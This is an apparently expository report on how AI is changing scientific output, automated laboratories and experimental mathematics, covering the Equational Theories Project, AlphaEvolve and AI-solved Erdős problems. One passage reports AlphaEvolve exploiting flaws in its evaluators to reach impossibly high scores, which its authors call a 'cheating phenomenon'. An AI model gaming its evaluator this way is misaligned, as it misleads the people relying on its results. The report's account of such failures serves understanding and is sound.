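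Three economists, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, objected to how the study dated AI adoption. The month before a scientist's first AI-assisted paper contains no such paper, so it tends to be a month of unusually low output. Output will then appear to jump at adoption even if AI has no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) with comparisons that avoid this problem. Scientists who showed signs of AI use in 2023 posted 17 to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, though other changes between those years could explain part of the increase. A deliberately conservative comparison gave an increase of about 7%. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these increases, and the smaller figures seem safer to rely on.

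Gains of that size among some authors may not be visible in a field's total. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that arXiv submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, roughly as fast as they had for decades. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 users deposited more structures than other researchers, but the field's total barely changed.

The evidence on quality is mixed and mostly indirect. Complex writing used to be a modest sign of a good paper, since preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference. Kusumegi and colleagues found the reverse in AI-assisted preprints, and also in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Editors have therefore lost a quick way to sort submissions just as they receive more of them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Springer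 Nature's submissions grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million, though AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports 146,932 citations to nonexistent papers in 2025, in four collections that cover only part of the literature. These citations were spread thinly across many papers, so a few careless authors can't account for them. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that research using AI as a method was retracted more often than other research, except in some physical sciences and engineering. However, Bekkerman and colleagues found no general decline in the vocabulary or structure of papers after 2022, which is only mildly reassuring because a well-organised paper can still be wrong.

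### What automated laboratories do

Scientists still have to run experiments, no matter how quickly they write papers. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on the results so far, and machines carry it out and measure the outcome.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small but complete automated laboratory whose task was to mix dyes so that they absorbed light in a specified way. In six runs of 48 rounds each, the system chose, dispensed and measured 288 mixtures in a little over 24 hours without anyone stepping in. The researchers had set up the equipment and chosen a task that suited it, since dyes mix easily and a standard instrument can measure the result. By contrast, *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) lists high temperatures, complex processing and several production steps as continuing obstacles to larger-scale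 automation.

More realistic work produces more exceptions. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), researchers used a language model to deal with failed analyses in a laboratory that makes thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The standard software failed on 20 of 203 measurements (about 10%). The model adjusted the analysis within fixed limits, recovered 16 of the 20 and reported no value for the other four (2% of all measurements). This could spare a scientist from supervising the system, but it didn't speed up film production.

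People also set limits on what the software may do. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an AI agent choose measurements in a chemistry laboratory, interpret the data, flag failed experiments and rank a set of oxidants. Chemists set the bounds of the campaign, and the system had to authorise and validate any action that would change the physical state of an experiment. The agent's ranking matched the one from an ordinary script, and chemists confirmed its readings of the data. The agent saved people some waiting and routine judgement, but they still chose the question.

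There is good reason for such limits. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a test in which AI agents wrote instructions for the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9% of 607 sets of instructions executable. The agents had trouble with container limits, volumes and safety rules. A bad command in a laboratory can waste scarce material or break an instrument, whereas a mathematician can throw away a bad proof attempt with almost no loss.

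A successful run doesn't by itself establish a discovery. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a changed reading can come from the sample, the apparatus or the measurement. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-Lab, a robotic system for making inorganic powders, but other scientists soon questioned whether its X-ray data identified the reported compounds and whether those compounds were new.

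The team re-analysed the data by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. In their *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The correction came more than two years after the original paper, so people took far longer to establish what the materials were than the laboratory had taken to make them.

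Most laboratories still depend on manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result suggests that advice alone doesn't replace manual skill, although the trial can't rule out a modest benefit and today's models are stronger.

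### Desk work has sped up more than experiments

If physical work limits the pace, theorists should gain more from the same AI than experimenters do. Contaldi found signs of this in arXiv submissions after late 2025, when developers released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend. The table compares each January-to-September total with the previous year's.

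| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-energy physics, theory | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| High-energy physics, experiment | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% |

Mathematics had the largest rise of any field. The most useful comparison is within high-energy physics, because theorists and experimenters there share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Growth in theory papers sped up sharply, while growth in experimental papers slowed. The comparison with earlier trends is less clear. Both groups were about 15% above them, but the trend for experimental papers was noisy and nearly flat. The biology figure is weak evidence because arXiv received only 249 biology papers in September 2026, and many biologists post elsewhere.

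Scientists also began to work alone more often. Single-author papers in condensed matter physics rose by 71%, while papers with several authors rose by 13%. In quantitative biology, single-author papers rose by 44% even as the total number of papers fell. Experimental particle physicists, who work in large collaborations around shared machines, showed no such shift.

For Contaldi's own paper, which was desk work, an AI agent under his direction collected the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours. He estimates the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Submission counts don't measure the quality of the extra papers, and something other than AI could have affected theoretical fields in early 2026. Still, the timing and the difference between theory and experiment both fit the idea that AI speeds up research most when scientists can do all of it at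 a desk.

In the natural sciences, individual output tends to rise soon after scientists adopt AI, and tools that depend on large datasets may draw attention towards fewer topics. Experiments speed up much less because they need equipment, materials and skilled people. If AI capability stayed fixed, laboratories could still build more automated equipment, but only for one physical process at a time.

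## Mathematics done as mass experiment: the Equational Theories Project and AlphaEvolve

A mathematical experiment needs only a computer, which tries thousands or millions of cases. Mathematicians then look for patterns in the results. In interviews that Epoch AI published before 2025, two Fields medalists expected AI to make such experiments far more common. Terence Tao predicted that mathematicians would "scan a million possible proof statements", sort the true from the false and draw empirical conclusions. He said mathematics was 99% theoretical only because the technology for experiments was missing. Timothy Gowers compared the computer to a test tube. A mathematician would put a problem in, shake it around and see what came out.

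The first half of Tao's forecast came true quickly. By April 2025 a group he organised had settled 22 million statements in algebra, and OpenAI's internal model later tried about 4,000 open problems. Much less of the second half, the empirical conclusions, has come true.

### Why the Polymath projects did not scale

The algebra project grew out of an earlier attempt to do mathematics in large groups. In January 2009 Gowers posted a problem on his blog and invited anyone with an idea to help. Within a few months, dozens of mathematicians had written thousands of comments and proved a sharper version of the Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in any colouring of a large enough grid. They published under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Another 15 Polymath projects followed over the next decade, according to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026).

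The most famous of them, Polymath 8, began with Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Participants worked on separate parts of the argument and reduced the figure to 246 in about a year. Tao says in a spring 2026 talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, that these projects were good at breadth because someone among the many readers would recognise a lemma from another field. But they seldom produced deep new ideas.

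They also depended on a moderator to read everything, because anyone could contribute a wrong step and one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Tao describes this as practically a full-time job. More volunteers contributed more ideas, but they also gave the same few people more to check.

In November 2023 Tao tried using Lean for the checking. He and three colleagues had just proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which describes sets of numbers whose pairwise sums coincide unusually often. He split the proof into lemmas of about five lines, volunteers claimed them one by one, and the group formalised all of it in about three weeks. That proof already existed on paper, but Tao's next project used the same arrangement to find new results.

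### 22 million questions about algebra

Tao announced the Equational Theories Project on 25 September 2024. Its subject is the magma, a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. Addition of whole numbers is an example of such an operation, but a magma's operation need not follow any of the familiar rules of arithmetic.

A law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements. The commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, uses the operation twice, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, uses it four times. There are 4,694 different laws that use it at most four times. For every ordered pair of them, the participants wanted to know whether every magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*).

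Some of the implications are easy to prove. Suppose a magma satisfies x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z. Then, for any element a, the square a ◇ a equals every product. All products are therefore equal, so the magma also satisfies x ◇ y = z ◇ w.

To show that an implication is false, one counterexample is enough. Does the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) imply x = x ◇ x? Take the numbers from 0 to 10, define x ◇ y as x + 7y, and keep only the remainder after division by 11. Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives

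- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = 8x + 14y, which leaves the same remainder as 8x + 3y
- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x.

The first law therefore holds. But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so the second law fails and the implication is false.

### How people, provers and Lean divided the work

A single magma can be a counterexample to many implications. If it obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, it refutes 100 × 4,594 = 459,400 implications. The participants used a computer to check all 4.3 billion possible operations on sets of two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Together, just 524 of these magmas refuted 13.6 million implications.

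| Outcome | Share of all pairs of laws | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a counterexample of at most four elements | 61.9% | Exhaustive search |
| True | 37.1% | Automated provers, then chaining |
| False, but with no counterexample that small | 1.0% | Larger searches, special formulas and constructions by people |

Automated theorem provers are programs that search for a chain of logical steps from assumptions to a conclusion. They are much older than language models, and one that the project used, Prover9, can prove every true implication on the list. Most of these implications didn't need their own proof, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. As a result, 10,657 direct proofs were enough to establish all 8.2 million true implications.

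Several methods could often settle the same question, so the share credited to each depends on how the questions are counted. According to an unofficial transcript of his talk, Tao credits the provers with roughly 95% of the questions and all the routine methods together with roughly 99%, leaving about 100 really hard ones for people.

More than fifty people contributed, some without graduate training in mathematics. They claimed tasks on a shared website, and software compiled each submission and rejected any proof that Lean did not accept. This checking let strangers and error-prone programs work together without anyone having to trust them, but Lean settled none of the questions itself. An ordinary program outside Lean did the final chaining, so that step has no formal proof.

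The pace was very uneven. Hartnett reports that volunteers resolved more than 99% of the questions within days and had only 238 left after a month, but that four were still open at the end of March 2025. The volunteers finished on 14 April. The hardest implication took several months and over 4,000 lines of Lean. One related question about finite magmas was still open when Bolan and colleagues published in December 2025.

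Language models played almost no part in the project. ChatGPT guessed a useful set of rewriting rules for one law, and models helped write code for the project's web pages, but on the hard cases they produced no ideas that people hadn't already had. By spring 2026, according to Tao, the leading models could solve 99.9% of the questions and supply Lean proofs, taking about 30 minutes for each. At that rate, all 22 million questions would take about 1,250 years of continuous running. Tao recommends starting with the tools that need the least computation and saving the leading models and the experts for whatever is left.

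The project's data have since provided a small test of how much users can get out of a fixed model. Without help, an open model that Tao mentions answered 55% of the true-or-false questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Contestants wrote one-page "cheat sheets" to include in the prompt, and the best raised the same model's score to between 80 and 90%. The model only had to answer true or false, which is easier than writing a proof.

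### What the 22 million answers taught

The figure of 37% mostly reflects how the participants drew up the list of laws, though it looks like the sort of empirical conclusion Tao had in mind. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 hold only in a magma with a single element. Such a magma obeys every law, so each of the 1,496 implies every law on the list. These laws account for about 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true implications.

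A neural network trained on 60% of the answers predicted unseen ones with 99.7% accuracy, and with only 1% it still reached 99.3%. This suggests that much of what a law implies can be predicted from its form. But a simple rule that answered "true" whenever the first law was one of those 1,496, and "false" otherwise, would be right about 95% of the time.

The more interesting discoveries came from the hard cases. To build some of the counterexamples, participants invented a "magma cohomology", a variant of a standard tool for studying how one algebraic structure can extend another. John Baez, an expert on cohomology who had called the project "a colossal waste of time", told Tao that he had never seen the construction before.

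Speed may have kept the project from making some discoveries of this kind. Bolan and colleagues developed a detailed theory of one law before anyone noticed that small finite counterexamples settled the same questions. They write that nobody would have found the theory if the computer had found the counterexamples first. They suspect that using the provers early kept them from finding other arguments worth knowing.

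### How AlphaEvolve searches

The Equational Theories Project worked on yes-or-no questions, while AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects that are as large, small or dense as possible. Tao and three colleagues tested it on 67 problems, mostly from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), reports the failures along with the successes.

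One of the problems is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 up to some limit. A set's score is the square of its size divided by that limit, and lower is better. For example, the differences between 0, 1, 4 and 6 include every whole number from 1 to 6, so this set scores 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.667. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers the range up to 6,166 and scores 2.6571.

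The user first writes an evaluator, a program that checks whether a proposed set is valid and calculates its score. AlphaEvolve starts from a few simple programs that produce such sets. A language model reads some of the better ones and writes variants, the evaluator runs and scores each variant, and the highest-scoring programs go back to the model for the next round. Usually each program searches for a good set rather than writing one down directly, and it has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best set found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a low-compute search through millions of candidates.

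AlphaEvolve lowered the record to 2.6390, but only after the mathematicians had shown it code for a known family of such sets. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano says an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the areas, needed a day or two for each.

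The quality of the results depended heavily on the user. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and that they got better at prompting it with practice. On a problem about small sets of points in a finite geometry, it failed to match the best known construction until they told it what size was possible, and then it found several. If AI capability were frozen, users could still make gains of this kind. They could also run more searches as prices fell. On one easy problem, many runs with a cheap model, costing a few dollars in total, beat the published record, but on a harder problem the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

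AlphaEvolve wasn't publicly available in April 2026, but outsiders have built open-source versions of it. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, uses one called OpenEvolve to search for grids of zeros and ones that avoid a forbidden pattern.

### Why the score matters

The loop needs a score to determine which programs survive, and it works best when a near miss scores higher than a hopeless attempt. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between the cylinders. This was better than counting the pairs that touched, because a program could improve its score by bringing two cylinders closer, even before they met.

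AlphaEvolve's search goes astray when the evaluator's score measures something slightly different from the mathematical question. The first problem the team tried involved an integral, which their evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve kept producing wildly irregular functions for which the errors in the estimate led to impossibly high scores. An evaluator that checks whether a function is positive only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on will likewise accept one that dips below zero in between. Georgiev and colleagues call getting high scores from such flaws in the evaluator a "cheating phenomenon".

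Experimenters have the same trouble with faulty instruments, but mathematicians can often remove the fault completely. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to lower a bound on how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. The search uses rounded arithmetic, but a separate program then converts the result to exact fractions and rechecks every condition, so rounding cannot have produced the new bound.

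But an exact check doesn't make the data complete. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to count ways of splitting certain ordered sets into chains. For the larger sets, the program ran out of computing capacity and found fewer ways, which wrongly suggested that the true number was falling.

### Patterns that come before proofs

Mathematicians were collecting data long before they had computers. In the late eighteenth century Gauss and Legendre used tables of primes to guess a formula for the number of primes below a given number, and others proved it in 1896. In the 1950s Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer began the computer calculations that led to their conjecture about elliptic curves.

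A recent discovery about the same curves shows how AI can help at this stage. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. For a prime p, one can count the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. There are usually about p such pairs. For p = 11, this curve has 16, five more than p.

In *Murmurations*, He, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simple machine-learning models to predict a curve's rank, a measure of how many rational solutions it has. The models did well, so the researchers looked at the models' weights for the different primes and saw waves. They then dropped the models and averaged the deviations over many curves of similar complexity, keeping even and odd ranks apart. As the primes grow, these averages swing up and down like a flock of starlings, which gave the pattern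 its name. The peaks occur in the same relative places for three separate sets of curves.

Experts agreed that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have seen this in their own data, but nobody had thought to take that average. Mathematicians have since proved theorems about murmurations in several related families of objects. Nina Zubrilina, for example, proved one for modular forms. But He and colleagues write that the meaning of the pattern is still under investigation.

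AlphaEvolve has produced a similar surprise. In October 2025 five mathematicians used it to look for complicated regions in networks that link the possible orderings of a deck of cards. When the number of cards was a power of two, the program it wrote shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians read those lines and recognised a huge higher-dimensional cube they had not been looking for, Quanta Magazine reports. One of them, Geordie Williamson, says he can now do an experiment in 20 minutes that used to take two weeks, though most of these experiments don't work.

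In 1993, mathematicians argued about whether to accept such a pattern as a result before anyone had proved it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn wanted speculative work to have a recognised place, as theory has in physics, with proof in the role of experiment. But they wanted authors to label it clearly and leave much of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. Otherwise, they warned in *Theoretical Mathematics*, a field could fill with half-established claims that nobody had a reason to settle. William Thurston replied that the aim of mathematics was human understanding, which proofs serve only in part.

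Doron Zeilberger went much further the same year in *Theorems for a Price*. He imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) was true with probability above 0.99999, and that complete certainty would cost $10 billion. He expected mathematicians to decide that certainty was often not worth the money.

Prices have indeed appeared, with Adamczewski and Bloom's five solved Erdős conjectures costing over $44,000 each, counting the failed attempts. Zeilberger's trade-off hardly arose for the laws of magmas, because certainty cost so little. The provers and searches could settle nearly all the implications conclusively, whereas the neural network would have been wrong about some 66,000 of them.

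There is also a good mathematical reason not to settle for the pattern, since a pattern can hold for thousands of cases and then fail. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. As one counts upwards, the primes with remainder 1 do not outnumber those with remainder 3 until 26,861.

### How far the laboratory comparison holds

The results of these projects are easier to repeat or check than those of laboratory experiments. The search that refuted 13.6 million implications would take a single processor core about a week, whereas determining one protein structure can cost $100,000. Anyone who repeats the search will get the same answer. AlphaEvolve's searches involve chance, so a second run may find a different object, but anyone can check the first object without repeating the search.

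The work is also starting to be organised like laboratory work. Bolan and colleagues compare the project's maintainers to the lead scientists of a large experiment, who spend most of their time assigning and reviewing other people's work. Lean removed the need to check each proof by hand, but people still had to check the definitions, repair the software and help newcomers. Tao hopes that experimental mathematics will develop alongside theoretical mathematics, as experiment and theory did in physics.

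How far mass experiment can grow in mathematics depends on how many questions suit it. The Equational Theories Project needed a long list of similar questions that people could work on separately with little background knowledge, and Tao picked the subject for that reason. AlphaEvolve needs an object that a computer can score. It can improve one side of a bound by finding a better example, but it cannot show that no better example exists. For the difference sets, the score has a theoretical lower bound of about 2.434, and no number of trials can establish where the true limit lies between that and 2.6390.

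Other programs can sometimes take over at that point. For one construction in a finite geometry, AlphaEvolve found the pattern, a second Google system proved that it always works, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at results that were already within reach and needed only time and the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

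Someone also has to put each question into a form the computer can use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they usually arrived with a clear objective but left many of the constraints unstated. Cheaper computing would let them run more experiments during a freeze, but they would still have to work out what to measure.

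## The Erdős problems: what each generation of models solved and left

Since 2025, people have tried nearly every strong AI model on a list of Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of mathematical problems in papers and letters, and often offered his own money for a solution. Some are curiosities that hardly anyone looked at again, while others became central to whole subfields. The history of the list gives a rough idea of how much each generation of models could solve, and of what happens when people keep trying similar models on the same problems.

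### The list and its forum

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems for his own use in early 2023 and put them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he hoped that modern techniques would clear up the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Where Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom chose the most sensible version. In August 2025 he added a comment section to the site, and professors, students and hobbyists began working together there.

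The forum allows certain kinds of AI contributions. Tao says that other sites, such as MathOverflow, have much stricter rules on these, and that this is one reason AI has made so much more progress on Erdős's problems than on other open questions.

### Counting the solved problems

*Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) charts snapshots of the site's database. The table adds the latest snapshot to earlier figures from Tao and Quanta Magazine.

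| Date | Solved | Unsolved | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 380 | about 600 | Slow and steady |
| Early 2026 | about 50 more | 600–700 | A burst, then a plateau |
| April 2026 | more | 600–700 | Rising again, helped by GPT-5.5 |
| August 2026 | 565 | 652 | |
| 17 October 2026 | 576 | 645 | |

The number of unsolved problems barely changed because Bloom kept adding to the list, which grew from about 1,000 problems to 1,221. Some of the additions must already have had solutions, so the rise in the number of problems marked solved overstates progress.

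A fairer comparison uses the same definition of "open" on two dates. There were 685 open problems on 2 February 2026, according to a discussion in the Lean community (2026), and 625 by the same rule in Willems's October data. The list also grew by 42 from the 1,179 problems reported in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. People and AI together therefore closed between 60 and about 100 problems in eight and a half months, or 7 to 12 a month. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, the site moved 111 problems from open to solved, or five to six a month. The pace rose after AI arrived, but averaged over the whole period, it roughly doubled at most.

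### Old solutions, shared work and autonomous proofs

Many of the early successes turned out to be solutions that already existed in the literature. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced that a language model had solved problem 333 by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had gone through 700 problems with its Gemini model, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding an old proof is useful, but it is little evidence of whether a model can produce a new one.

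In other cases, people and models share the work. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, says AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He takes an idea from a model, works out why it succeeds, and simplifies and generalises it. The site's statuses don't distinguish this kind of work from a proof copied from a chat window.

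On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This was the first largely autonomous solution for which nobody could find an earlier proof. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians improved on its result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

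Until that month, most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom. The companies had stronger models, but the amateurs had time and were willing to try one problem after another.

### The plateau

Progress plateaued in early 2026 because, according to Tao, several AI systems and several people had already looked at all the easy problems. The plateau is the most direct evidence of what a capability freeze might look like. A new ability produces a burst of solutions, and then progress slows even though hundreds of problems are still open.

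The plateau lasted a few months at most, though, which gave users little time to find better ways of working with the same models. The models were not quite fixed either, since GPT-5.4 was available alongside GPT-5.2 by April. Tao calls the release of GPT-5.5 a big factor in the recovery, which suggests that users needed a stronger model to make progress again. But one of the best results of that spring, on problem 1196, came from GPT-5.4 Pro.

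Adamczewski and Bloom got cleaner evidence by running one version of GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on their 68 hard Erdős conjectures. The model settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It settled a third in two attempts out of four, and two more in one attempt out of three. On 56 others it completed 172 attempts and settled none. If its average chance on those had been even 2% per attempt, 172 failures would have had a probability of only about 3%, so most of the list was out of reach at that level of spending.

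By 29 October, people and AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's running tally. Many of these solutions came together in OpenAI's October release, which used a stronger model. The better model seems to have achieved far more than extra attempts with the old one. The comparison is not exact, because Astra had to write each proof in Lean within a budget, while OpenAI could also publish proofs in ordinary prose.

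### How a fixed model runs out of problems

Depletion means that users gradually use up the problems a given model can solve. Suppose that 600 problems are open and that a fixed model is able to solve 60 of them, or 10%. An attempt on one of those 60 succeeds one time in three, and an attempt on any of the other 540 always fails. Nobody knows in advance which problems are which, so in each round users try every problem that is still open, at $300 an attempt. After *k* rounds, the expected number of solutions is

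60 × (1 − (2/3)^*k*)

| Round | Attempts | New solutions | Total solved | Cost of each new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 20 | 20 | $9,000 |
| 2 | 580 | 13 | 33 | $13,000 |
| 3 | 567 | 9 | 42 | $19,000 |
| 5 | 552 | 4 | 52 | $42,000 |
| 10 | 542 | 0.5 | 59 | $312,000 |

The total rises quickly and then flattens just below 60. A new solution costs about 35 times as much in round ten as in round one, even though the model is equally capable, because by then users spend almost all their money on problems it cannot solve.

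When attempts cost less, users move along this curve faster, but its limit stays the same. If the price fell 4.7-fold in a year, the slower of the rates Roodman and Bye found, a solution in round five would cost about $9,000, as much as a solution in round one cost before the drop. Users could then afford the later rounds but would still end up with 60 solutions.

Better elicitation can raise the success rate on problems already within the model's reach or bring new problems within reach. A prompt that raised the success rate from one in three to one in two would give 45 solutions after two rounds instead of 33, with the same limit of 60. A new method that brought another 30 problems within reach would raise the limit to 90 and start a second burst of solutions.

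Barreto and Price found simple ways to elicit better results from GPT-5.2. The model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price also used the model to check each proposed solution in a new chat, and repeated this until the argument seemed to hold. Nobody has measured how many problems these methods added, or whether they only led the model to the same solutions sooner.

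Newly posed problems keep the curve from going completely flat. If mathematicians kept posing 50 new problems a year and a frozen model could solve 10% of them, users would get about five more solutions a year. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open questions for people to give to their AI agents, including many conjectures about integer sequences. If the model could solve 10% of those too, it would solve more than 5,700, though many might interest very few people.

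A rate of 10% is plausible for a strong model and a mixed list of problems. OpenAI's unreleased model obtained a full or partial result on about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried in October. A sharp division between 60 solvable problems and 540 impossible ones is less realistic. Adamczewski and Bloom's results ranged from six successes in six attempts to one in three, and some of the problems the model failed to solve may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being solved. With a long tail of such problems, the curve bends more gently and a fall in price matters more.

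### Problem 1196 and the theorem without a name

A solution can also make other problems solvable, which the simple curve leaves out. Problem 1196 is an example. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. To measure the size of a primitive set, mathematicians add up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*, where log is the natural logarithm. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, this total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Jared Lichtman of Stanford had lowered the proven bound to about 1.399.

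In April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and took another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others then rewrote and extended the argument. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains that it depends on random walks from large numbers down to their divisors.

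1. From a number *n*, the walk moves to *n*/*q*, where *q* is a power of a prime that divides *n*. It chooses *q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*. Here Λ(*q*), the von Mangoldt function, equals log *p* if *q* is a power of the prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. From 12, the walk divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 4 with probability 28%, and by 3 with probability 44%. The probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12, and the same happens for every *n*.

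2. Each number on a walk divides all the earlier ones. A walk can therefore visit at most one member of a primitive set.

3. Now imagine a great many walks coming down from very large numbers, arranged so that an amount 1/(*n* log *n*) passes through each number *n*. For this to be consistent, the amount arriving at *n* from its multiples *nq* has to match. It is the sum of Λ(*q*)/(*nq* log²(*nq*)) over all *q*, which does come to about 1/(*n* log *n*).

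4. The total amount that crosses from *x* or above to below *x* is about 1. Every walk that visits a member of the set later makes that crossing, and no walk visits two members. The amounts 1/(*a* log *a*) for all the members therefore add up to at most about 1, which is the conjecture. The error is at most a constant divided by log *x*.

Step 3 needs Mertens' theorem, a standard nineteenth-century result that the sum of Λ(*q*)/*q* over all *q* up to *y* differs from log *y* by at most a constant. A number theorist would simply cite it by name. Tao says that the model's proof, about ten pages long, instead stated the theorem as a lemma and proved it from scratch without naming it. A reader could easily mistake this routine lemma for the main idea of the proof.

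The new step was the choice of walk. Earlier work had, in effect, always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. The model used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but that nobody had tried on this problem. Scientific American reports that the raw proof was poor and that an expert had to sift out the idea.

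It is unclear how the model found that idea. In the comments under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao noted that similar walks run into complications that this one avoids, and that the model was in some sense "lucky". Another commenter gave a structural reason why this walk works so well, but also suspected some luck. OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning shows it considering random walks, switching to a search for counterexamples, and then returning to them, but the von Mangoldt function never appears. If luck played a large part, the same model may solve other problems that it has failed on once or twice.

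Alexeev and colleagues then used the idea to prove a second conjecture by the same three mathematicians (problem 1217) and a corrected form of a conjecture by Banks and Martin that had long guided the field. They also found a shorter proof of a theorem by Lichtman. AI helped with several of these results to varying degrees. So a fixed model could contribute to more solutions than it can find alone, if people understand its best proofs well enough to reuse them.

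### The queue of unchecked solutions

Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets. Barreto helped him find people who could, but many other submissions have come without such help. Tao describes a typical post in which somebody reports that, after many sessions with GPT-5, they have a proof that has passed several AI checks. The person adds that they have no time to go through the details and would be grateful if others did.

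The wiki page that tracks AI contributions used to have one or two entries waiting for assessment, and volunteers would spend an hour reading them. By early May 2026, about 20 were waiting. Bloom says people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages, written and checked by an AI model, that "no human is going to read". Tao blames the incentives, because the first person to post a solution gets the credit and nobody gains much by cleaning it up afterwards.

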